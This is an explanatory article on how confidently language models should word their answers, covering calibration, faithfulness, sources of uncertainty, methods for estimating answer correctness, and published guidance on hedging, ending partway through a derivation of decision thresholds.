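# Hedging and appropriate confidence in language model answers

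## Hedging, confidence and the kinds of uncertainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". People hedge all the time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also hedge, but less reliably. When a model's answer might be wrong, the model can present it as settled, qualify it, ask the user for more detail, or give no answer. Researchers study how sure an answer ought to sound, given how likely it is to be right. The field is young, though linguists and psychologists have studied for decades how people signal doubt to one another. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted 53 relevant publications since 2022. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from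 mistakes.

Take an everyday question: "Can I charge my new laptop with my old phone charger?" Here are four possible replies.

- "Yes, that will work."
- "This might work, depending on your situation."
- "Probably, though slowly, if the laptop charges through a USB-C port. If it only has a round power socket, no."
- "I don't know."

The flat yes gives the reader no reason to check, even though it is false if the laptop has a round socket. "Depending on your situation" is true of every charger and laptop, so it doesn't help the reader, though it sounds more careful. The reply about the USB-C port prompts the reader to look at the side of the laptop, which quickly answers most of the question. "I don't know" at least makes clear that they should look elsewhere. It is the right reply if the model has nothing to offer, but it leaves out useful information if the model could have mentioned the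 port.

A useful hedge conveys a probability ("probably"), a condition ("if it has a USB-C port") or a source of doubt ("my information is from 2023"). An empty hedge conveys none of these. One way to spot an empty hedge is to check whether it could ever be wrong. "Probably" is wrong if most answers hedged that way turn out to be false, but nothing could show that "depending on your situation" was wrong. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line, giving little or no credit for "empty filler with no real limit on certainty". It still counts a bare "it depends" as hedging, because it measures whether wording makes the other person less inclined to argue. That is a reasonable goal in a debate, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a charger will work.

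### How a model writes, and why fluency proves little

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the token that came next. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this loop checks facts. Given the words "The composer died in", the model will supply a year whether its training text mentioned the composer ten thousand times or never. The grammar and assured tone come from patterns found throughout the training text, but the year may come from a single page, or only from the general pattern that a year follows such words. A person who is guessing will sometimes slow down or stumble, but a model's prose can be equally smooth whether or not it has information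 about the composer.

Chatbots often give wrong answers without hedging, which can look odd to anyone used to human experts. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, as Ulmer and colleagues recount. Those systems are old now, but a later study found the same pattern. In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on factual questions, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

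A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) treats this randomness as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the user's prompt and the knowledge stored in the model. Researchers can also use the variation between answers to detect uncertainty that the wording of any single answer doesn't show.

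### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic marker | Any expression that signals how sure the speaker is | "certainly", "perhaps" |
| Hedge | An epistemic marker that weakens the claim | "I think it's Nouakchott" |
| Internal confidence | The chance of being right that researchers can estimate from the model's behaviour or activations (its internal signals), whatever its words | 18 of 20 repeat answers agree on 1961, which suggests about 0.9 |
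| Stated confidence | The certainty that the answer expresses, as a number or in words | "I'm about 70% sure" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and accuracy | Of 100 claims marked "70% sure", about 70 are true |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between stated and internal confidence | Repeat answers split evenly between two dates, and the reply reads "it's a toss-up" |
| Overconfidence | Stated confidence above the accuracy achieved | Of 100 claims marked "90% sure", 60 are true |
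| Abstention | Declining to give an answer | "I don't know" |

Papers define "abstention" differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so its figures are not comparable with counts of "I don't know" answers alone.

Calibration and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but a model can have either without the other. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Tanzania twenty times and it flatly answers Dar es Salaam every time. The capital is Dodoma, so the answer is wrong, but it is faithful because its certain wording matches the model's internal certainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them.

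For the opposite case, suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches "I'm 60% sure" to every answer. Its internal confidence is 0.9 on 40 of them, and 36 of those are right. Its internal confidence is 0.4 on the other 60, and 24 of those are right. In total, 60 of the 100 are right, so the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it is unfaithful to the model's internal confidence in every answer, too low on the 40 and too high on the 60, and the reader cannot tell which answers to check.

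*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures how closely the wording of a response matches the model's confidence. It splits the response into separate claims and scores each one twice. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores, so hedging a claim that the model would repeat every time lowers it as much as stating an uncertain claim decisively. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives two low-scoring examples from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Asked who produced *Yuva*, the model answered with decisiveness 1.0 and confidence 0.40, for a faithfulness of 0.40. Another answer had decisiveness 0.35 and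 confidence 1.0, for a faithfulness of 0.35.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that faithfulness is at least attainable, because matching words to an internal state requires only information already inside the model, while matching them to the world requires knowing the world. But a faithful answer can still be wrong. A faithful "I'm confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and the person asking in the Tanzania case wants to know the capital, not whether the model would repeat itself. Faithful hedges help that person only to the extent that the model's internal confidence tracks the truth.

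### Where the doubt comes from

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise in the subject itself and can't. This division fits conversation badly. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that an ambiguous question fits neither category, since no amount of training resolves the ambiguity but asking the user one question does. When deciding how to word an answer, it is more practical to sort doubts by what would remove them.

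Missing knowledge is the simplest case. The question is clear and has one answer, but the training text covered it thinly or not at all. The problem is worse on specialist topics. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested got 57.4% of their specialist answers wrong, compared with 34.0% of their general ones. Good wording attributes the uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge and still includes anything useful, as in "I don't have reliable information on this; my best guess is 1962." Searching for a document may fix the problem, and so may longer reasoning if the model has the facts but has difficulty combining them.

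Outdated knowledge is harder to detect, because the model may show no sign of uncertainty. If every page in the training text names the same chief executive, the model's repeated answers will all agree, and they will all be wrong the day after she resigns. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists events after training among the causes of overconfident errors. Better models don't necessarily handle this better. Among the models from 2024 and early 2025 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, those that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training. The reader needs a date. "As of early 2025 it was X; this may have changed" is much more useful than "I think it's X", which doesn't explain why the answer is uncertain.

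New facts about the world fix both of these problems, but they don't clarify an ambiguous request. In one example from *AbstentionBench*, an owner says their dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her. Even a model with extensive veterinary knowledge can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. It should ask for the weight or give a conditional answer, such as that a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg at that dose.

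Sadi and colleagues tested whether models notice when a question is missing information. They wrote 142 questions in two forms, one complete and one with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete versions and answered the rest. The error rate among those answers was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Some of the incomplete questions still gave strong clues, so guessing was sometimes reasonable, but readers still need to be told when an answer is a guess.

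Models can also make the reverse mistake and treat a question as ambiguous when the problem is their own lack of knowledge. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, told models to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step. GPT-4o correctly recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions, but only 19% of those where a document was missing and 20% of those that were too hard for it. Given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about London, a model might ask whether the user meant London. These models are at least two generations old, and the set-up explicitly offered asking as an option, which may be why they asked so much more readily than the ones in the Geronimo test. Answering a clarifying question takes the user time whatever the cause of the model's uncertainty, and *Can Multiple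 Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced a model's uncertainty most when the cause was ambiguity and only modestly when it was a knowledge gap.

When a question has no single definite answer, the right wording depends on why. If someone asks for the name of an animal that lives in the desert, dozens of answers are correct, so "a camel" needs no hedge. A method that measures confidence by agreement between repeated answers will underestimate it here, because the model will name different animals. If someone asks which of two novels is better, the reply should name the standard it applies ("for plot, the earlier one"). If nobody has settled the matter, "nobody knows" is more accurate than "I don't know", which suggests that a better-informed source would have the answer.

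Questions about the future involve another kind of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use the weather in 2050 as an example of a question that a model should always answer with "I don't know". That is right for the weather on a given afternoon that year, though the model could still describe what is typical for the season. For tomorrow's weather, the model should give a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. More data will make that estimate more precise, but the outcome will remain uncertain.

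"I'm not sure" can describe at least five different situations. Depending on the situation, the reader's best next step is to look up the answer, check the date, supply a detail, pick a standard, or plan for more than one outcome.

### From confidence to action

A hedge matters because it affects what the reader does. The model's internal confidence shapes its wording, the wording shapes the reader's belief, and the belief shapes the reader's action. Any of these steps can fail on its own. The unhedged answer about *Yuva* failed at the first step, because its wording didn't reflect the model's internal confidence.

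People tend to assume a model is sure of its answer when it doesn't hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on openings like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones like "The answer is" about as often. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up roughly 90% of the time. The study was small, and participants had only the wording to go on, which probably exaggerates the effect. Even when readers notice a hedge, they differ considerably in the probability they assign to the same word.

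Whether a reader should act on a claim depends on what is at stake as well as how likely they think the claim is to be true. A reader who is 80% sure of a claim can reasonably rely on it to try a phone charger, but not to decide how much medicine to give a dog.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges lowered people's sense of the AI's confidence more than their belief that it was correct. The experimenters placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. On these turns, people's sense of its confidence fell by 50 points, their estimate that it was correct fell by only 17, and the share who accepted its output fell from 59% to 34%. No deployed model has hedges placed this accurately, because no one is there to identify its errors. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty signal, 69% of them landed on real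 errors. Where they landed on correct turns, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

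## Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

To hedge the answers that need it, a developer must first estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The six main ways to do this require different kinds of access to the model. Some use only the model's text. Others need the probabilities the model computes for each token, which some companies don't release. Probes need the model's activations, which outsiders can record only from open-weight models.

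| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of one token | One short call |
| Sampling and measuring agreement | Text only | Usually 5 to 20 more answers, plus a check of which ones mean the same |
| Asking for a percentage | Text only | A few tokens |
| Reading the hedges | Text only | A phrase list, or one call to a second model |
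| Probe | Activations | Almost none, after training on answers already marked right or wrong |

Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random and 1.0 when it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Many researchers also report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

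### Token probabilities

Suppose someone asks when a little-known composer died, and the model replies with a sentence of eleven tokens, the last of which is "1912". The cheapest estimate of its confidence is an average of the probabilities that it gave to those tokens. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, multiplied the probabilities of all n tokens in a response and took the nth root:

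confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the ten ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and the year has 0.70, the average confidence is 0.96, which barely reflects the doubt about the year. Scoring the year alone gives 0.70, which is far more useful. This works for quiz questions, but it is much harder for three paragraphs of travel advice, where someone would first have to pick out the tokens that express the claims.

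Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may be very likely to answer 1912 but divide that probability between "He died in 1912" and "The composer's death came in 1912", which lowers the score of both sentences. The method is also often unavailable. Tao and colleagues had no usable token probabilities for Anthropic's Claude models, DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o-series.

### Asking whether the answer is true

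Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more direct method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was correct. They used the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence and called it P(True). This avoids the wording problem because the verdict is a single token.

They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, given the right format, and that P(True) extended the approach to open-ended questions. P(True) worked better when the model first saw many of its own sampled answers. In the composer example, a model that sees 1913 and 1921 alongside 1912 has evidence that the year is in doubt. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. This ability partly generalized to new kinds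 of tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

The weakness of P(True) is that the same training produces both the answer and the check. If the model's training text gave the wrong year, the model will probably rate that year as correct.

When a company hides token probabilities, a developer can ask the model whether its answer is correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one method that does this, BSDetector. It scores "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" as 1, 0.5 and 0, then takes a weighted average of that score and the agreement between repeated answers, with 70% of the weight on agreement.

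### Sampling and semantic entropy

Sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with its randomness switched on, and measuring how much the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Wang and Zhang describe the procedure.

Say the model answers the question about the composer ten times. Seven answers say 1912, two say 1913 and one says 1921. Some are full sentences and others a bare year, so the first step is to group them by meaning. A small second model checks each pair, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The groups here hold 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the answers, so the agreement for 1912 is 0.7. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

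H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Each answer has its own agreement score, but entropy is a single value for the whole question. If the reply on the user's screen is 1921, its agreement is only 0.1, but the entropy is still 0.80. Agreement is therefore the better guide to how strongly to hedge a particular sentence. Entropy also reflects how the other answers are split. If all three had been 1913, the most common answer's agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would drop to 0.61.

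Entropy also has to be converted into a confidence score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a function that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0. One function of that shape, e^(−H), turns 0.80 nats into 0.45, well below the agreement of 0.7. Neither figure can be treated as the probability that 1912 is right until someone has checked such figures against questions with known answers. Both figures also depend on the randomness setting, since a lower setting makes the same model repeat an answer more often.

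The grouping step can go wrong in methods that compare answers by embedding, which turn each answer into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. "He died in 1912" and "He died in 1913" come out very close, though they can't both be true. Wang and Zhang found that methods that check whether one answer implies or contradicts another were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only by a point or two.

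### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models give several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as "1912 (70%), 1913 (20%)". Wang and Zhang explain that spreading belief over several candidates helps reduce overconfidence. The request needs only text and adds a few tokens, which makes it attractive for commercial chatbots.

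Later work has made the resulting numbers look much less reliable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. They then offered the models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.7 points on average, so a model that is at least that confident should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

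The form of the request also mattered a great deal. When the same models chose from five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", their choices barely correlated with the percentages they gave (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kadavath and colleagues had already attached the condition "in the right format" to their good results, and that condition matters more than it seemed to in 2022.

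Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, based on those labels, with a probe and with sampling on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence had the smallest calibration error because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28% across questions. Sampling agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, and bigger models may well give steadier numbers.

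Newer prompts are designed to make the percentage harder to inflate. One has the model divide 100% among candidate answers, including "none of the above". Another method, DiNCo, also has the model rate its confidence in competing answers. Suppose it gives 0.9 for 1912 and 0.6 for 1913. At most one can be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 and gets 0.6. It then averages that with the sampling agreement of 0.7, for a final confidence of 0.65.

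### Reading the hedges

A developer can also leave the answer as it is and convert its hedges into a number. Tian and colleagues did this with a fixed list that assigns each phrase a value. Tao and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to score how certain a response sounds. Their instructions to the judge include an example in which a claim that starts with "I think" scores 0.8 and "I don't know" scores 0.0.

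Fixed lists can be wrong because models don't use phrases in the order a dictionary would suggest. For GPT-4o on science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports a mean probability of 0.68 for "almost certain" and 0.71 for "I think". A list that ranks "almost certain" far above "I think" would put those answers in the wrong order.

Judge models have their own biases. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave eleven expressions of uncertainty to 19 models and found that the models assigned too high a probability to "unlikely" and "improbable". A judge with that bias would read too much confidence into an answer hedged with those words. Asking the models to explain their numbers made each model more consistent but increased disagreement between models, so changing the judge can change the score. If an answer's hedges don't match the answering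 model's internal confidence, no judge can recover that confidence from the text.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard form:

p(right) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations, marks each answer right or wrong, and finds the w and b that best predict the marks. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) used 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 1,600 right, and reached a discrimination score of 0.93.

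Marking answers as right or wrong takes the most work, and it is hard to avoid. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted to marked answers scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on three small models, while activation features that needed no marks scored at most 0.62.

Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run, and it can work before the model starts its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after the question and before the answer in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other knowledge tests, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. This improves on the P(IK) work of 2022. A system could use such a probe to start a search before the model answers.

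A probe may also learn to recognize hard questions from their wording rather than detect the model's confidence. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, for example, and the words in a question often indicate which kind it is. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that saw only which words the question contained. At the first layer where the probes became informative, they failed to beat the word classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. At their best layers, all 11 probes beat it, but choosing the best of 21 layers after seeing the scores makes a probe look more accurate than it is.

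*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. A classifier that saw only surface features of the question and answer scored 0.56 to 0.59, close to chance, when predicting whether a model would endorse its answer, change it, or get a second attempt right. The two results are compatible, since a question's wording may be a good predictor of whether a model will waver on it but a poor one of whether the model will keep a particular answer.

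### Mistakes that a model repeats

All of these methods rely on signals from the model that wrote the answer, and some mistakes barely affect those signals. The model that named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital in all twenty samples has an agreement of 1.0 and an entropy of 0, the same scores it would get for naming Paris as the capital of France every time. Sampling depends on a model giving different answers on different runs when it lacks the right information. That often happens with an obscure date, where several years are about equally likely, but when the training text favours one particular wrong answer, more samples would only repeat it.

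Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 further samples and compared them with wrong answers that varied. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46 on the ones that repeated. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to get more confidence than right ones. This is almost true by definition, since every repeated error has perfect agreement and some right answers do not.

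The other methods' scores also fell, but by less. The score for token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the score for P(True) fell from 0.76 to 0.63. A probe trained on the same kind of question fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and one trained on trivia scored only 0.73 on the repeated errors.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of mistakes. The study used models from 2024 and did not establish what causes the repeated errors.

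A second model helps detect errors that the first one repeats, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined that probe with one trained on the first model's activations. This raised the score on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Even a 3-billion-parameter second model gave a small improvement in a separate test.

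### Why two large comparisons disagree

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions in subjects from law to physics. Each model was told to hedge if unsure, and it wrote a short explanation, chose a letter, and gave its confidence as a percentage. They then scored that single response in three ways, using its token probabilities, its stated percentage, and a judge's reading of its hedges with the percentage removed. On average, the hedge-based scores performed best, improving on the next-best method by roughly 10% on both discrimination and calibration error.

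That average hides a split between weak and strong models, which shows in their discrimination scores:

| Model | Percentage | Token probabilities | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 0.78 | not available | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

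In the small models, hedges appear to predict correctness far better than the alternatives, but much of that advantage comes from formatting errors. Small models often ignored the required format, and the judge tended to mark malformed responses, which were often wrong, as uncertain. In several of the strongest models, hedges do no better than the alternatives, or do worse. The experimenters also had to drop an average of 17% of all responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them.

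The June 2026 evaluation by Wang and Zhang points the other way. They tested 24 methods that need only text on four models from 2025: two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their four question sets were open-ended and one was multiple-choice. Reading hedges came last among the single-response methods. The average discrimination scores for a selection of the methods were:

| Method | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
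|---|---|---|
| Percentage for one answer | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Hedges, by phrase list | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Distribution over candidate answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Distribution over candidates, averaged over five samples | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.77 |

SteerConf gives a model the same question under several prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and assigns higher confidence when the answer and the model's stated percentage stay the same. But the most cautious prompt affected GPT-5-mini so strongly that its calibration error on one set of conversational questions rose to 0.44.

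The disagreement about hedges is more likely to come from how the studies read hedges than from the task format. A phrase list gives "I think" the same value wherever it appears, while a judge assesses the full explanation, including any wavering between two options. Task format can't be the whole reason, because the phrase list also did poorly on multiple-choice questions. The choice of models matters too, since Wang and Zhang tested no models as weak as the small ones that gave hedges their biggest lead. Trying a judge and a phrase list on the same answers would be the direct test, but neither study did this.

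The two studies agree more about sampling than they appear to. Tao and colleagues left sampling out of their main comparison because of the computation it requires, and because semantic entropy describes a question more than a particular answer. But they did test ten-sample agreement on the Qwen3 family. For the 0.6B model, agreement scored 0.63 and hedges scored 0.76. For the 32B model, agreement scored 0.82 and hedges scored 0.71, with calibration errors of 0.08 and 0.22 respectively. In both studies, repeated answers seem to add information once a model is good enough to follow instructions.

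### Choosing a method

- With text access and one call per question, ask for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. On open-ended questions this did about as well as five-sample semantic entropy.
- With a budget for five calls, repeat that request and average the probabilities within each group of answers that mean the same.
- With token probabilities and short factual answers, score only the tokens that carry the fact. For longer answers, P(True) is safer because it doesn't depend on the wording.
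- With an open-weight model, heavy traffic and a couple of thousand marked answers, train a probe. Test it on a subject that was not in its training questions, and against a classifier that sees only the question's words.
- With nothing but finished text, such as a log of old conversations, use a judge model to score the hedges, after checking what numbers it gives to phrases like "unlikely".
- Where a mistake would be costly, add a second model from another developer, since the first one may repeat its errors.

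Any of these methods should be tested on questions like the ones its users will ask. Tao and colleagues found that hedges separated right answers from wrong ones over 10% better in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. A good score on physics problems is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work in a legal assistant.

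## Deciding whether to assert, qualify, ask or decline

Suppose a developer estimates that a model has a 70% chance of being right about the year a little-known composer died. The model could state the year without qualification, hedge it, look it up, ask the user for more detail or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much a hedge, a search or a question would help.

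### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* advises models, as a rule of thumb, to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The word "should" covers people who might prefer not to know. Someone about to take a medicine needs to hear that the dose is a guess, even if they are inclined to take it anyway. The model can leave out doubts that couldn't affect any decision. The case for mentioning a doubt grows with the model's uncertainty and with the harm a wrong answer could do.

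OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A model that always hedges can't reach the top outcome on this list, and one that always declines can't reach the top two. But a model has to choose its wording before anyone knows whether its answer is right, so besides the ranking it needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

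Two of OpenAI's examples involve MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters computed from a piece of text, often to check that a file hasn't changed. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model can recall it, and OpenAI wants the model to state it plainly. Adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. The model has not memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. OpenAI treats a wrong hash as a violation even when the model hedges with "I believe", and as a worse one when it doesn't. The chance of guessing all 32 characters is practically zero, and a hash with one wrong character is useless.

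In another example, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing). The approved reply gives this as the typical explanation, lists common causes such as dehydration and certain medications, and suggests standing up slowly and seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The diagnosis needs the most careful hedging because a mistake could delay treatment, while standing up slowly does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. The example comes from OpenAI's rules on medical, legal and financial topics, under which models should inform users but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, so the model should qualify the diagnosis even when it is nearly certain.

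OpenAI doesn't apply its own ranking rigidly. On a hard competition maths problem, it grades both a wrong solution that flags its own doubtful assumption and an admission of failure after several attempts as minor faults, although the ranking would put the admission higher. A likely reason is that a reader can check a flagged assumption, and the rest of the working may still be useful, whereas nobody can spot a wrong hash by looking at it. Replying "This question is too hard for me" without trying is a violation.

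By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in conversational language and to give percentages only when asked. A model with no leading guess can say "I don't know", and one with a shaky guess can say "I think". The model can also give the reason for its doubt if that is relevant, as in "if my information is up to date". When asked for an opinion, the model should present its answer as subjective rather than uncertain.

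These details come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. The guidance on uncertainty is a default that users and developers can override, even implicitly. It describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow it.

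Anthropic takes a similar position, in less detail, in the January 2026 version of the constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and counts needless caveats among the familiar failures of over-caution. Anthropic doesn't rank outcomes as OpenAI does, and leaves more to the model's judgement. Neither company treats extra hedging as a safe default. When OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026, it reported cutting both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

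### From a ranking to thresholds

OpenAI's ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than the next. The values below are invented. The second column is for ordinary questions, and the third is for questions where mistakes are ten times as harmful.

| Outcome | Ordinary stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
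| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −20 |

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. At ordinary stakes, the expected values are:

hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

flat answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

no answer: 0

Hedging scores higher than silence when 1.3p − 0.5 > 0, which means p > 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. A flat answer scores higher than a hedged one when 3p − 2 > 1.3p − 0.5, which means p > 1.5/1.7, or about 88%. At 70%, the composer's year has an expected score of 0.41 points hedged and 0.10 points stated flatly, so the model should hedge.

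At high stakes, a hedged answer is worth 5.8p − 5 and a flat answer is worth 21p − 20. Hedging is now better than not answering only when p is above 5/5.8, or about 86%. A flat answer is better than a hedged one only when 15.2p > 15, which means p is above about 99%.

| Best choice | Ordinary stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Below 38% | Below 86% |
| Hedge | 38% to 88% | 86% to 99% |
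| State flatly | Above 88% | Above 99% |

With these values, serious questions mostly call for declining, and the range in which hedging is best shrinks from about 50 percentage points to about 12. This result depends on the assumption that a hedged mistake also loses ten times as many points. If the hedge leads the user to ask a pharmacist first, a hedged mistake might lose only 1 point while a flat one still loses 20. Hedging is then better than declining above 1/1.8, or about 56%, and remains the best choice up to 99%. A hedge is far more useful when it leads to a check, which is a good reason for the dizziness reply to describe the symptoms that call for a doctor.

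The thresholds also depend on how much a hedge reduces the value of a right answer. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth r, a hedged wrong one −w and a confident wrong one −W. Then the general conditions, written as odds, are:

hedging beats silence when p/(1 − p) > w/r

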